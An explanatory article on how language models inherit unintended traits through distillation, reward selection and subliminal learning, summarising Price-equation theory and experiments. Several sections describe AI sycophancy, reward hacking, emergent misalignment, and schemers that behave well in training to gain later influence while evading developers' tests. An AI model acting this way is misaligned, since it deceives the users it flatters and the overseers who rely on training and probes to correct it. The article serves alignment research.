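# Unintended traits passed on when AI models are selected or distilled for capability

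## How a model acquires traits nobody asked for

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose much of their training data and many of their methods by checking whether the resulting model does better on tests of ability. The model often has other tendencies too, such as flattering users, showing a political slant or refusing to discuss certain subjects. A trait is a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour, and it is unintended if nobody was aiming for it when they picked the data, the reward or the saved copy of the model that produced it.

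Suppose a team wants a small, cheap model that is good at school mathematics. It collects 50,000 problems, has a stronger model write out worked solutions, discards those with wrong final answers and trains the small model on the rest. The small model's score on a standard maths test rises from 40% to 62%, and the team releases it. Weeks later, users notice that it praises weak essays and gives in whenever they push back, which the old version did not do. The stronger model has the same habit. Nobody on the team wanted it, the maths test could not have detected it, and the team finds no compliments when it searches the 50,000 solutions.

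The team's method is called distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested something close to the invented case with a harmless trait. They instructed a teacher to favour a certain animal, had it solve school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, and deleted every solution that was wrong or mentioned the animal. Students built on five open models gained an average of 23 percentage points on GSM8K. The probability that they named the animal when asked for a favourite rose by an average of 3.3 points, while it hardly changed in students of a neutral teacher. Gemma 3 4B accounted for most of that average, with a rise of 13 points; the other four models changed by about one point or less. The invented case is therefore possible but not necessarily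 the usual outcome, and in this experiment the teacher and student were copies of the same model.

### The stages of training and the choices in them

Training starts from a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are random. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers first train the network on large collections of text, a stage called pretraining. This produces a base model, which is generally not yet suited to any specific use. Everything done afterward to turn it into an assistant is called post-training.

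Few developers publish the details of their choices, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of a family of open models. The models are modest in size, at 7 and 32 billion weights, but the outline is common, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence.

Olmo's developers pretrained it on 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, then trained it on 100 billion more in a midtraining stage that leans towards maths, code and instructions. They made many of their decisions about data by training small trial models and comparing them on benchmarks for maths, code, science and general knowledge, none of which measure how the eventual assistant will treat people.

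The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example prompts and answers, for which the developer chooses a teacher. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.27 million examples, with most of the answers written by two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team ran the code in the answers to check that it worked, and chose which sets of prompts to include by training on each and checking the results on nine benchmarks. It also deleted answers that mentioned other developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. These filters targeted inherited traits that the team could anticipate, but the team didn't check for habits of the teachers that no filter or benchmark covered.

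The next stage is preference tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. Ettinger and colleagues made 200,000 such pairs by taking the better answer from Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and the worse one from a model in the same family about a fiftieth of the size. They wanted the answers to differ in the quality of their reasoning. But the two models presumably differ in other ways too, such as tone, and the training pushes the new model towards the larger one's answers in all these respects at once.

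In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A rollout is one such answer, or one sequence of actions if the model is working as an agent. Olmo's RL builds on a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt the model produces a group of *G* rollouts, and each rollout *i* gets an advantage

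*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G),

where *r*ᵢ is its reward. Training pushes rollouts with a positive advantage up and those with a negative one down. What earns the reward is the developer's choice. In maths, a checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Code has to pass tests, and for chat another language model gives a mark between 0 and 1. The maths reward thus depends on the final answer alone, while the update changes the probability of the whole text, including its tone and the way it addresses the user.

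Olmo's results show side effects of RL. When the team extended one run from 750 steps to 2,300, the model's score on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 20 points, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell by five. Its safety score rose by 15 points, although the list of RL prompts has no safety category. The team recorded the chat and safety changes only because its evaluation suite happened to test for them.

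At every stage, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and have to pick one. For SFT at the larger size, Olmo's developers tried four learning rates (settings for how far each update moves the weights), ranked the checkpoints on their evaluation suite, and then asked the candidates a set of informal "vibe-test" questions. The SFT model they chose is a merge, meaning a weighted average of two checkpoints' weights. The suite covers maths, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge, chat and safety, but not flattery. If two candidates had tied on ability and one had flattered more, only the informal questions could have shown the difference.

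Some developers now also combine models by distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for domains such as maths, coding and instruction following, each with SFT and then RL, and a single student that learns to match them all. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with twelve specialists. Each prompt went to exactly one specialist, and the student was trained only to match that specialist's probabilities for every next token. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), frontier developers increasingly train their specialists from a shared checkpoint in this way. Teacher and student then start from the same weights, a condition known as shared initialisation, under which hidden traits transfer most reliably. Scores in maths or coding can confirm that the student acquired a specialist's skill, but not what else it acquired.

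To see how much each training stage contributes to a model's traits, researchers at Google DeepMind took the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only SFT, and compared them with the released versions. The scores were very similar on tests of moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating, and on 50,000 real user prompts. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits therefore seem to be in place before RL begins, which makes the choice of SFT data, and of who writes it, the most influential one. The researchers do not extend the finding to other model families. Olmo's safety shifted by 15 points during extra RL, which is a good reason for that caution.

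### What counts as a trait and how researchers score one

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the notion of a trait an exact form. A scoring function *s*(*x*, *a*) assigns a number to a prompt *x* and an answer *a*, for instance 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The trait level at training step *t* is the expected score,

*T*ₜ = Σ Prₜ(*x*, *a*) *s*(*x*, *a*),

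where the sum runs over all pairs of prompt and answer and Prₜ is the probability of each pair at that step. With a yes-or-no score, the trait level is simply the rate at which the trait occurs. It depends on the prompts as well as on the model: a model may flatter people who show it their poems and never flatter anyone who asks for a recipe.

Researchers can't check every possible answer, so they fix a set of questions, sample some answers and estimate how often a trait appears. The grader is usually an autorater, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Google DeepMind's researchers used one to study date confusion, a tendency in Gemini to doubt that the year is 2026. They wrote 800 prompts that ask for a summary of a document dated 2026, then measured the percentage of responses in which the autorater found such doubt. To measure negative emotion, they repeatedly told the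 model that it was wrong and had the autorater grade the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

Autoraters make mistakes. Google DeepMind's researchers warned that many of the positive marks on the 50,000 user prompts were probably false. A single rate is therefore weak evidence, and a comparison is more informative. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning, scores the change from the original model and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. The original model's score shows how much of the trait was already there, and training on the harmless set shows how much of the change any similar training would have caused. Even so, the same paper notes that scores for identical outputs can shift substantially with a different judge or threshold.

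Researchers can measure some traits without an autorater. Yanagisawa and colleagues asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and measured the probability that its reply begins with the animal in question. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Soubki and colleagues gave a model 512 arithmetic questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints from the user. They calculated how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it. A model that is merely bad at arithmetic would score about zero, because its errors do not follow the hints. The team in the invented case could have run such a test before and after training, and again on a student of a teacher that does not flatter.

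Many of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This takes less compute than training all the weights, so researchers can repeat a training run many times, changing one thing each time.

Emergent misalignment is broadly bad behaviour that results from narrow training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. These models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, while models trained on secure code, or on insecure code for teaching purposes, did not.

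Reward hacking is scoring well without doing the task. In one of Google DeepMind's tests, a model has to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it cannot edit, and an autorater counts the rollouts in which the model cheats.

### Three ways for a trait to arrive

The flattery in the invented case might have been visible in the data. If the teacher had opened one solution in ten with a compliment, the student would have copied the compliments too, and the team's search would have found them. Olmo's filter for answers that mention other developers guards against this kind of copying. Milder examples are harder to catch. Google DeepMind's researchers list them among the possible reasons why deleting suspect examples from SFT data so often fails, since a model may still learn the obvious form of a trait from examples that show it too weakly for the filter to detect.

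A model can also acquire a trait because the trait is correlated with what the developer selects for. If a model's correct answers happen to be friendlier than its wrong ones, rewarding correctness also makes the model friendlier. This doesn't require any friendly examples in a dataset, because the model writes the text itself during RL. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. Selection among finished models can work in the same way, because a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best maths score also keeps that checkpoint's other traits.

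Finally, a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from outputs about something else, even when a reader could find no link between the data and the trait. This is called subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an example in which the trait was a preference for owls.

These causes all look the same to the team that discovers the trait, which sees only that the trait has become more frequent, but the repair depends on the cause. Deleting examples helps if they contain the trait, but does little if the trait is correlated with the reward. If the data have no visible link to the trait, a filter can't identify which examples to remove. Google DeepMind's researchers use the term "hereditary trait" for one that passes from teacher to student in ordinary distillation, whatever the mechanism.

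### Why distillation matters in 2026

Models now write much of the text that other models learn from. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A trait in one model can therefore reach its successors, and it can also reach competitors' models. Olmo's developers openly used answers from Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models to train it. Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

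*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and lists DeepSeek R1 among the models built with such data. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, Chan reported for the Associated Press in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). If the agencies are right about R1, a habit of an American model could have passed to R1 and from there to Olmo 3.

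This kind of inheritance differs from model collapse, the better-known worry about AI-written data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as a loss of quality and diversity that builds up over repeated rounds of training on models' output. A student model can inherit a trait in a single round, and its scores may not drop as a result.

### Kinds of evidence

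Mathematical work can show exactly when selecting for one trait must change another, but not how large the effect will be in a particular product, because that depends on correlations that have to be measured. Controlled experiments can establish cause by planting a trait in a teacher model, or rewarding one behaviour and tracking another, and comparing the results with those from a neutral teacher or an untouched model. Most of them use small models and traits that are easy to count, such as a favourite animal. Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini study traits that arose by accident in a commercial model, but outsiders cannot repeat them because they have no access to the pretraining-only models. Reports from deployed systems, such as those on the goblin habit in OpenAI's models, are the best guide to which unintended traits reach the public, though the explanations come after the fact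 and often from the developer alone.

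## Theory: how selection moves traits that are not rewarded

In 1970, George Price published an equation that biologists use to describe how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues have shown that it also describes a language model in training, with answers in the place of animals. They compare the effect on unrewarded traits to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, spotted coats and curled tails.

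### Deriving the Price equation for training

Treat each pair of a prompt *x* and an answer *a* as one member of a population. A training step changes its probability by a factor

*w*(*x*, *a*) = Prₜ₊₁(*x*, *a*) / Prₜ(*x*, *a*).

If the step makes an answer 20% more likely, its *w* is 1.2. E[…] is the average over the model's answers, weighted by their probability before the step. E[*w*] = 1 because multiplying each answer's old probability by its *w* gives the new probabilities, which add up to 1.

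The trait level before the step is *T*ₜ = E[*s*], the average trait score. The step may also change the scores themselves, from *s* to *s* + Δ*s*. The new trait level is the average of the new scores under the new probabilities:

*T*ₜ₊₁ = E[*w*(*s* + Δ*s*)] = E[*ws*] + E[*w*Δ*s*].

Subtracting the old level gives

Δ*T* = E[*ws*] − E[*s*] + E[*w*Δ*s*].

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that is E[*ws*] − E[*w*]E[*s*], and since E[*w*] = 1, it equals E[*ws*] − E[*s*]. So

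Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*) + E[*w*Δ*s*].

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when the answers that become more likely tend to be the ones that show the trait. The transmission term, E[*w*Δ*s*], measures how far the score of the same answer shifts. If the scoring method stays the same, this term is zero for a trait that is visible in the output, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it.

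Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question. Three are correct, and two of those flatter the user. Training rewards only correctness.

| Answer | Correct | Trait score *s* | Probability before | *w* | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| B | yes | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| C | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| D | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

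E[*ws*] is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.6 and E[*s*] is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.1. Flattery rises from 50% to 60%, although the reward did not depend on it. If the flattering answers had been A and D, the same update would have lowered flattery to 40%. If the wrong answer disappears and A, B and C remain equally likely, flattery stops rising at two thirds, because all three remaining answers are correct and earn the same reward.

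Now suppose *s* is a reading taken inside the network, and the update also lowers this reading from 1 to 0.8 for both A and B. The transmission term is then 2 × 0.30 × (−0.2) = −0.12. The trait level falls from 0.50 to 0.48, even though selection raised it by 0.10.

When the set of prompts is fixed, only differences between answers to the same prompt can contribute to the covariance, because the probabilities of the answers to each prompt add up to 1 before and after the step, and so *w* averages 1 for each prompt. If a model flatters everyone who shares a poem and nobody who asks for a recipe, selection cannot change how often it flatters, however well its answers to the poem prompts score.

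Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not target it and its selection term, averaged over a run, is not zero. Almost any untargeted trait would qualify, because the average is rarely exactly zero, so the size of the change matters more than whether the trait counts as a hitchhiker.

### Tests on a table of probabilities and two small models

The Price equation follows from definitions, so no experiment can refute it, but estimates of its terms can be wrong. Researchers have to estimate them from samples because nobody can list every answer a language model might give. Soubki and colleagues sampled answers from one checkpoint, scored them, and calculated how likely the next checkpoint was to write exactly the same text. They divided that probability by the first checkpoint's probability to get *w*. They then compared the estimated covariance with the change in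 the trait, which they measured on separate samples.

They began with a case small enough to count every answer, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each of the 8,192 pairs had a random quality, which set its chance of earning a reward, and either had or lacked a trait. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality, but the reward never depended on it. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common where it correlated with high quality and less common where it correlated with low quality. The sum of the covariances matched the trait's curves, as it must when every answer can be counted.

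The table also let them check how much sampling the method needs. With at least 64 sampled pairs per update, the estimate of the total change was within about half a percentage point of the true value. With fewer, it was off by as much as 2.4 points.

The second test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion weights, and the hint-following measure of sycophancy. The model answered four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, earning a reward of 1 for the correct letter and 0 otherwise. In five versions of the test, each question came with a line in which a user suggested an option, and these hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A sixth version had no hints. Each version had three runs of 100 updates, with different random seeds.

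All the hints in the test after training were wrong. One of the three models trained with 50% accurate hints ended up copying almost every hint, as did two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. Hints had almost no influence by the end on models trained with 10% or 25% accurate hints, or with no hints. The model trained without hints had learned the arithmetic and got 99% of the questions right when they came without a hint. On a scale from 0 (hints have no effect) to 1 (the model copies all of them), the average estimate from the Price equation was within 0.016 of the measured change in every version.

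A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying hints increases the reward only if they are right more often than that, which fits the pattern. But this also means that copying was a way to earn the reward, which makes it more like a shortcut than like the foxes' ears. The table of probabilities more clearly demonstrates a trait that plays no part in earning the reward. Copying also varied between seeds. With the same questions, reward and hint accuracy, one run produced a model that copied nearly everything and another did not.

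The third test tracked traits inside a model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only some kinds of text. Soubki and colleagues applied one to the thirteenth of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with 2 billion weights. They picked 15 of its 32,768 features: the five whose activity correlated most strongly with correct answers to school maths problems, the five that correlated most strongly with wrong answers, and five with almost no correlation either way. For each feature, an answer's trait score was the feature's highest activation anywhere in that answer.

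They then trained the model on maths with RL for 20 updates, using LoRA to change only the layers above the one they were reading. The same text therefore always gave the same reading, which kept the transmission term at zero. The share of correct answers in the training batches rose from 16% to 63%. Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change had happened by the third to fifth update. The model kept improving at maths after that, so a lack of anything left to learn does not explain why the features levelled off. Across individual updates, the estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

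Real training rarely freezes half the network, so a repeat of the experiment used LoRA in every layer. Selection still explained nearly all of the change in features that went with wrong answers. For features that went with correct answers, the transmission term was on average 55% as large as the total change. One of these features moved like the reading in the example above. Over the first three updates, selection raised it by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so it fell overall in all three runs. The first estimates of these numbers were unreliable because a few of the 512 samples carried nearly all the weight, but measurements on fresh answers gave the same signs.

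When an internal probe monitors a dangerous trait, a falling reading may mean that the behaviour is becoming rarer, or only that the network now represents it differently. Soubki and colleagues recommend rechecking such probes as training proceeds.

### What the equation can predict in advance

Computing *w* requires the model from after the step, so the equation explains a change once it has happened. Soubki and colleagues describe it as an accounting mechanism rather than a forecast. A forecast would also need a rule for how *w* and the scores change from one step to the next, which they leave to future work.

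But *w* depends on more than reward. An update changes weights that all answers share, so training on one answer changes the probability of many others, including answers the model never sampled. The correlation between a trait and the reward also shifts as the model improves. For example, one neutral feature initially had about zero correlation with correctness, yet in one run selection lowered it by 0.14 in three updates.

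Developers can still predict some effects of selection before training. Selection cannot change how common a trait is if every answer shows it or none do. A rare trait spreads slowly at first. If 1% of answers flatter and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely, flattery rises only to 1.2%, though repeated updates compound. An easy way to decide which traits to watch is to sample answers from the starting model and check which traits correlate with reward. In the internal-feature experiment, that correlation usually predicted the direction of the change, but it was not a good guide to its size.

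The equation also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ*s*,

where λ sets how heavily the trait counts. This gives answers with the trait a disadvantage that can cancel the correlation. Soubki and colleagues propose it but do not test it, and it can work only for a trait that the developer has thought of and can score.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

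A covariance does not show what caused it. Flattery might rise because correct answers happen to be friendlier, because a model that grades chat answers scores flattering ones higher, or because training on some other task generalised. The selection term could be the same in all three cases, but the developer would need to fix something different in each.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It is meant to quantify the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, so that researchers can compare and test arguments they have so far made mostly in words. The team checked the framework against real training across different RL pipelines and models. One prediction is that, with the same amount of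 compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

The two formalisms suit different tasks. The Price equation applies to any kind of training and any score, and an auditor needs only two checkpoints and some samples to use it. But it combines everything that changed an answer's probability into a single number. Trait Selection Decomposition applies only to RL and is meant to identify the pressure responsible for a trait, which a developer needs to know when deciding which environments or rewards to change. Apollo Research presents this as the way to develop interventions that address the root cause of misaligned traits.

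### The behavioural selection model

Such frameworks are meant to sharpen verbal arguments, most of which are about motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gathers these arguments into one scheme. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside an AI that influences what the AI does. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions seem likely to bring about a particular result. It need not involve feelings, and it can be as simple as closing every bracket in a piece of code.

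To predict which motivations will survive, one draws a graph of causes, places a candidate motivation on it, and asks whether pursuing that motivation would also give the patterns behind the behaviour more influence over the deployed AI. In the post's example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, and a higher reward increases this influence. Suppose the agent wants the reward recorded in its log files to be high. If it edits only the log, it gains no influence. If its best way to raise the recorded reward is to pass more tests, the recorded and real rewards rise together, and training strengthens the motivation. In the post's words, "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". This is the same idea as a positive selection term, applied to motives instead of visible behaviour.

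In the simplest version of the graph, three different kinds of AI could all do as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something else that closely determines whether training strengthens them. Schemers want some long-term result, such as power, and behave well in training because they need influence to get it. The third kind has a patchwork of narrow motives, each useful in some situations, which together get the maximum reward. If the reward is flawed, an AI with the motives the developer intended can do worse than all three. For example, an AI that always follows its instructions will get less reward than one that ignores them whenever doing so increases reward.

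No trait score based on output can separate a schemer from a reward-seeker if both would write the same answers in training. Each answer has the same *w* and *s* whichever model wrote it, so no covariance computed from those answers can reveal the difference. The two models might still act quite differently after release.

Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add implicit priors, meaning everything other than reward that makes a motive more or less likely. One such influence is habits from pretraining. Many current models probably finish RL without certain forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. A simpler motive may also be easier for a network to represent. There are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways to want reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to reason from its goal to good behaviour, and training may favour an AI that skips this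 step. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a schemer must be able to recognise when good behaviour no longer serves its goal. If training never uses that ability, it may be lost, leaving an AI that seeks reward for its own sake.

These considerations support different conclusions, and nobody has measured how much each one matters. The model can be used to rank possibilities and explain why they are possible, but not to estimate their probabilities.

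The simplest graph also leaves out the developers, who test a model before release and change the training if they dislike the result. They could offer an AI a real, high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motives, whereas an AI that wants influence would refuse in order to avoid detection. Such tests therefore select against reward-seekers, and selection among finished models can favour traits that reward alone would not.

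Reflection is another gap in the theory, because an AI that thinks about its own goals might revise them for reasons that reward never selected. One possible answer is that training strengthens a habit of reflection, like any other cognitive pattern, only if the resulting behaviour earns reward. This holds while training continues, but it is less reassuring about an AI that first reaches new conclusions after release, when its behaviour no longer changes its weights.

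If training strengthens whichever motive produced a rewarded action, as this model holds, then an AI's reasons for acting matter, and developers may be able to influence them. In inoculation prompting, developers change the training instructions to permit the behaviour that the reward encourages, so that an AI that cheats is following instructions. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that nobody can yet tell in advance whether this works as intended. The training might still strengthen reward-seeking, but tie it to other features of the environments where it was rewarded.

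### Toy models of varied training

The behavioural selection model gives a reason why selection might favour general motives over a patchwork of narrow habits. When the AI enters a new environment, it has no narrow habit suited to it. If it can still work out what would earn reward, training reinforces a general motive such as reward-seeking. Each narrow habit is reinforced only in its own environment, while the general motive is reinforced in all of them.

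*Physics of RL* turns this into a mathematical toy model. In Puria's summary, each environment offers several motives, and each motive leads to behaviour with some expected reward. A well-rewarded behaviour becomes more skilful and strengthens its motive at the expense of the others. Both effects carry over to other environments, more strongly the more similar those environments are.

A simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose that each update in an environment multiplies the strength of the local habit by 1.1 and that of general reward-seeking by 1.05, and that each habit begins 50 times as strong as reward-seeking. After 100 updates in a single environment, the habit is about 5,200 times as strong as reward-seeking. If the same 100 updates are spread evenly over 20 environments, each local habit gets only five updates and grows by a factor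 of 1.6, while reward-seeking gets all 100 and grows by a factor of 131. Reward-seeking ends up 1.6 times as strong as each habit, even though it gains less per update.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still come to dominate, if the training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. This means that the variety needed follows a power law,

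*D* ≈ *C* · *p*⁻ᵏ,

where *D* is the variety of the training, *p* is the initial probability of reward-seeking, and *C* and *k* are constants. If *k* were one half, for instance, reward-seeking that started out 100 times less likely would need 10 times as much variety to win.

All of this depends on transfer between environments. In the calculation, an update in one environment strengthened reward-seeking in all the others, and a commenter on *Physics of RL* states the same condition explicitly. The commenter also credits the post with a point the behavioural selection model had missed, that some motives may be selected because AIs with those motives learn faster. An AI that reasons explicitly about reward may do this badly at first but find effective strategies sooner, and then apply them in other environments.

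Transfer may be weak if the AI can easily tell environments apart. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that mixes several objectives in sequence, as most post-training now does. It distinguishes three outcomes: a generalist, a model that behaves differently depending on which environment it recognises, and a model that keeps switching strategies. The outcome depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how much pressure there is to share circuits between them. Variety alone therefore does not guarantee a general motive. The evidence from actual models is also mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce in Olmo 3 the growth in reward-seeking that Apollo Research and OpenAI had found in o3.

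Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's traits just before RL affect what RL does to them, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The table of probabilities in the tests above shows how these dynamics can arise. Each answer in the table has an adjustable score that determines its probability, and GRPO changes the scores using the advantages of a group of sampled answers. Those advantages add up to zero, so the score of an answer outside the sample does not change. If two answers are equally good but the model initially samples one ten times as often, that answer gets most of the early reinforcement.

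The same holds for motives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that training can reward only what the model tries. If an honest and a manipulative way of doing a task would earn the same reward, the outcome may depend on which one the model is inclined to try first.

The same point follows from *w* being a ratio, because multiplying a probability of zero by anything leaves it at zero. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, but a behaviour that it would produce once in a billion rollouts will in practice never earn a reward. *Select and Improve* (2026) presents experiments in which RL worked largely by selecting among strategies the model had already met in pretraining, with different strategies used for different problems. Sometimes RL also improved the strategies themselves, but this was a secondary source of the gains.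 If large models behave similarly, most of the traits that RL can amplify come from earlier training stages, which would fit the finding that Gemini's safety-relevant traits are largely in place before RL begins.

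## Experiments with data unrelated to the trait

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on lists of three-digit numbers can begin to name the cat as its favourite animal if the model that wrote the lists was instructed to love cats. Such lists cannot express a fondness for cats, so they cannot be selected for or against it. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with many models, traits and kinds of data, and its success depends on details of the training unrelated to the trait.

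### The experiment with number sequences

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) divides the experiment into four steps. A researcher first gives a teacher model a trait, usually through a system prompt (an instruction the model reads before every conversation). The teacher then answers thousands of unrelated requests. A student, normally a copy of the same model without that prompt, trains on the requests and answers. Finally, the researcher asks the student about the trait.

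*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the experiment in which the teacher continued sequences of numbers under a prompt that began "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The researchers discarded badly formatted answers, trained the student on 10,000 of the rest with LoRA, and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, many times each. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered "cat" 2.0% of the time. After training on the teacher's numbers, it did so 67.7% of the time, averaged over six runs. The runs varied a good deal, and the 95% confidence interval for that average is 49% to 86%.

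Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also showed that the teacher can get its trait from fine-tuning instead of a prompt, and that code and written reasoning can carry traits. In one test, they trained students on a misaligned teacher's chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A judge model removed any reasoning that might encourage bad behaviour, but the students still became misaligned.

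### What the controls rule out

Training on numbers of any kind might change a model's answers about animals. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested this in five models, using 7,500 sequences per student. Numbers from a neutral teacher changed the probability of naming a given animal by an average of 0.03 percentage points, while numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for the animal raised it by 3.0 points. The increase was largest in Qwen2.5-7B, at 9.1 points, and the smallest Qwen model did not change in the expected direction. These figures are much lower than 67.7% partly because Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged over several animals and over the course of training.

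Another possibility is that the numbers contain a code. Blank and colleagues had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, look for one. Its instructions listed the number 9, because cats proverbially have nine lives, and the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard computer encoding. The effect remained after this filtering, but a filter can catch only links that its designers thought of or the second model can recognize.

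A teacher from a different family provides a better test. If the numbers carried a message that any reader could decode, any student should be able to learn from them. Blank and colleagues trained several students on numbers from cat-loving teachers and measured how often each one named the cat:

| Teacher | Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
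| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo 3 7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The preference for cats passed only to the student that started from the teacher's weights, not even to models of similar design from the same family. Tests with dogs and tigers also showed no clear transfer between Qwen and OLMo.

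What the student has learned is less certain. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that an experiment with an owl-loving teacher cannot show whether the student acquires the love of owls or only the concept of an owl, since either could make it say "owl" more often. Blank and colleagues report that students of a cat-loving teacher never name the cat as their least favourite animal, which is evidence against the idea that only the concept is passed on.

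Counting a single word, such as "wolf", can also miss part of what a student acquires. Students of a teacher that prefers wolves often choose the wolverine, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a teacher's trait can make related traits more likely in the student.

### Other traits and other kinds of data

Subliminal learning can alter a model's whole manner, not just a one-word answer such as its favourite animal. Blank and colleagues gave one teacher a love of haiku and told another that it was a pirate, and both then wrote number sequences. When asked about a river, the haiku-loving teacher's student replied with a three-line poem that began "Whispering currents flow". The pirate teacher's student introduced itself as Captain Jack.

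Less meaningful habits can also transfer. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* examines a preference for a certain answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference transferred in seven of eight models, with shifts from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. The smallest shifts would make no practical difference, but a 10-point shift could noticeably distort a benchmark score.

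Bozoukov and colleagues, in a December 2025 post, and Gisler, He and Qiu, in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), replaced the numbers with ordinary prose. Both groups had a biased teacher paraphrase existing text and trained students on the paraphrases. Gisler's team used a strict judge to check that meaning and sentiment stayed the same. The bias still passed to the students, even through text that explicitly contradicted it, according to Jürß and Liò in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026). Blank and colleagues reproduced the basic result with Llama-3.1-8B and a preference for tigers. They used Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, and found the effect in code too.

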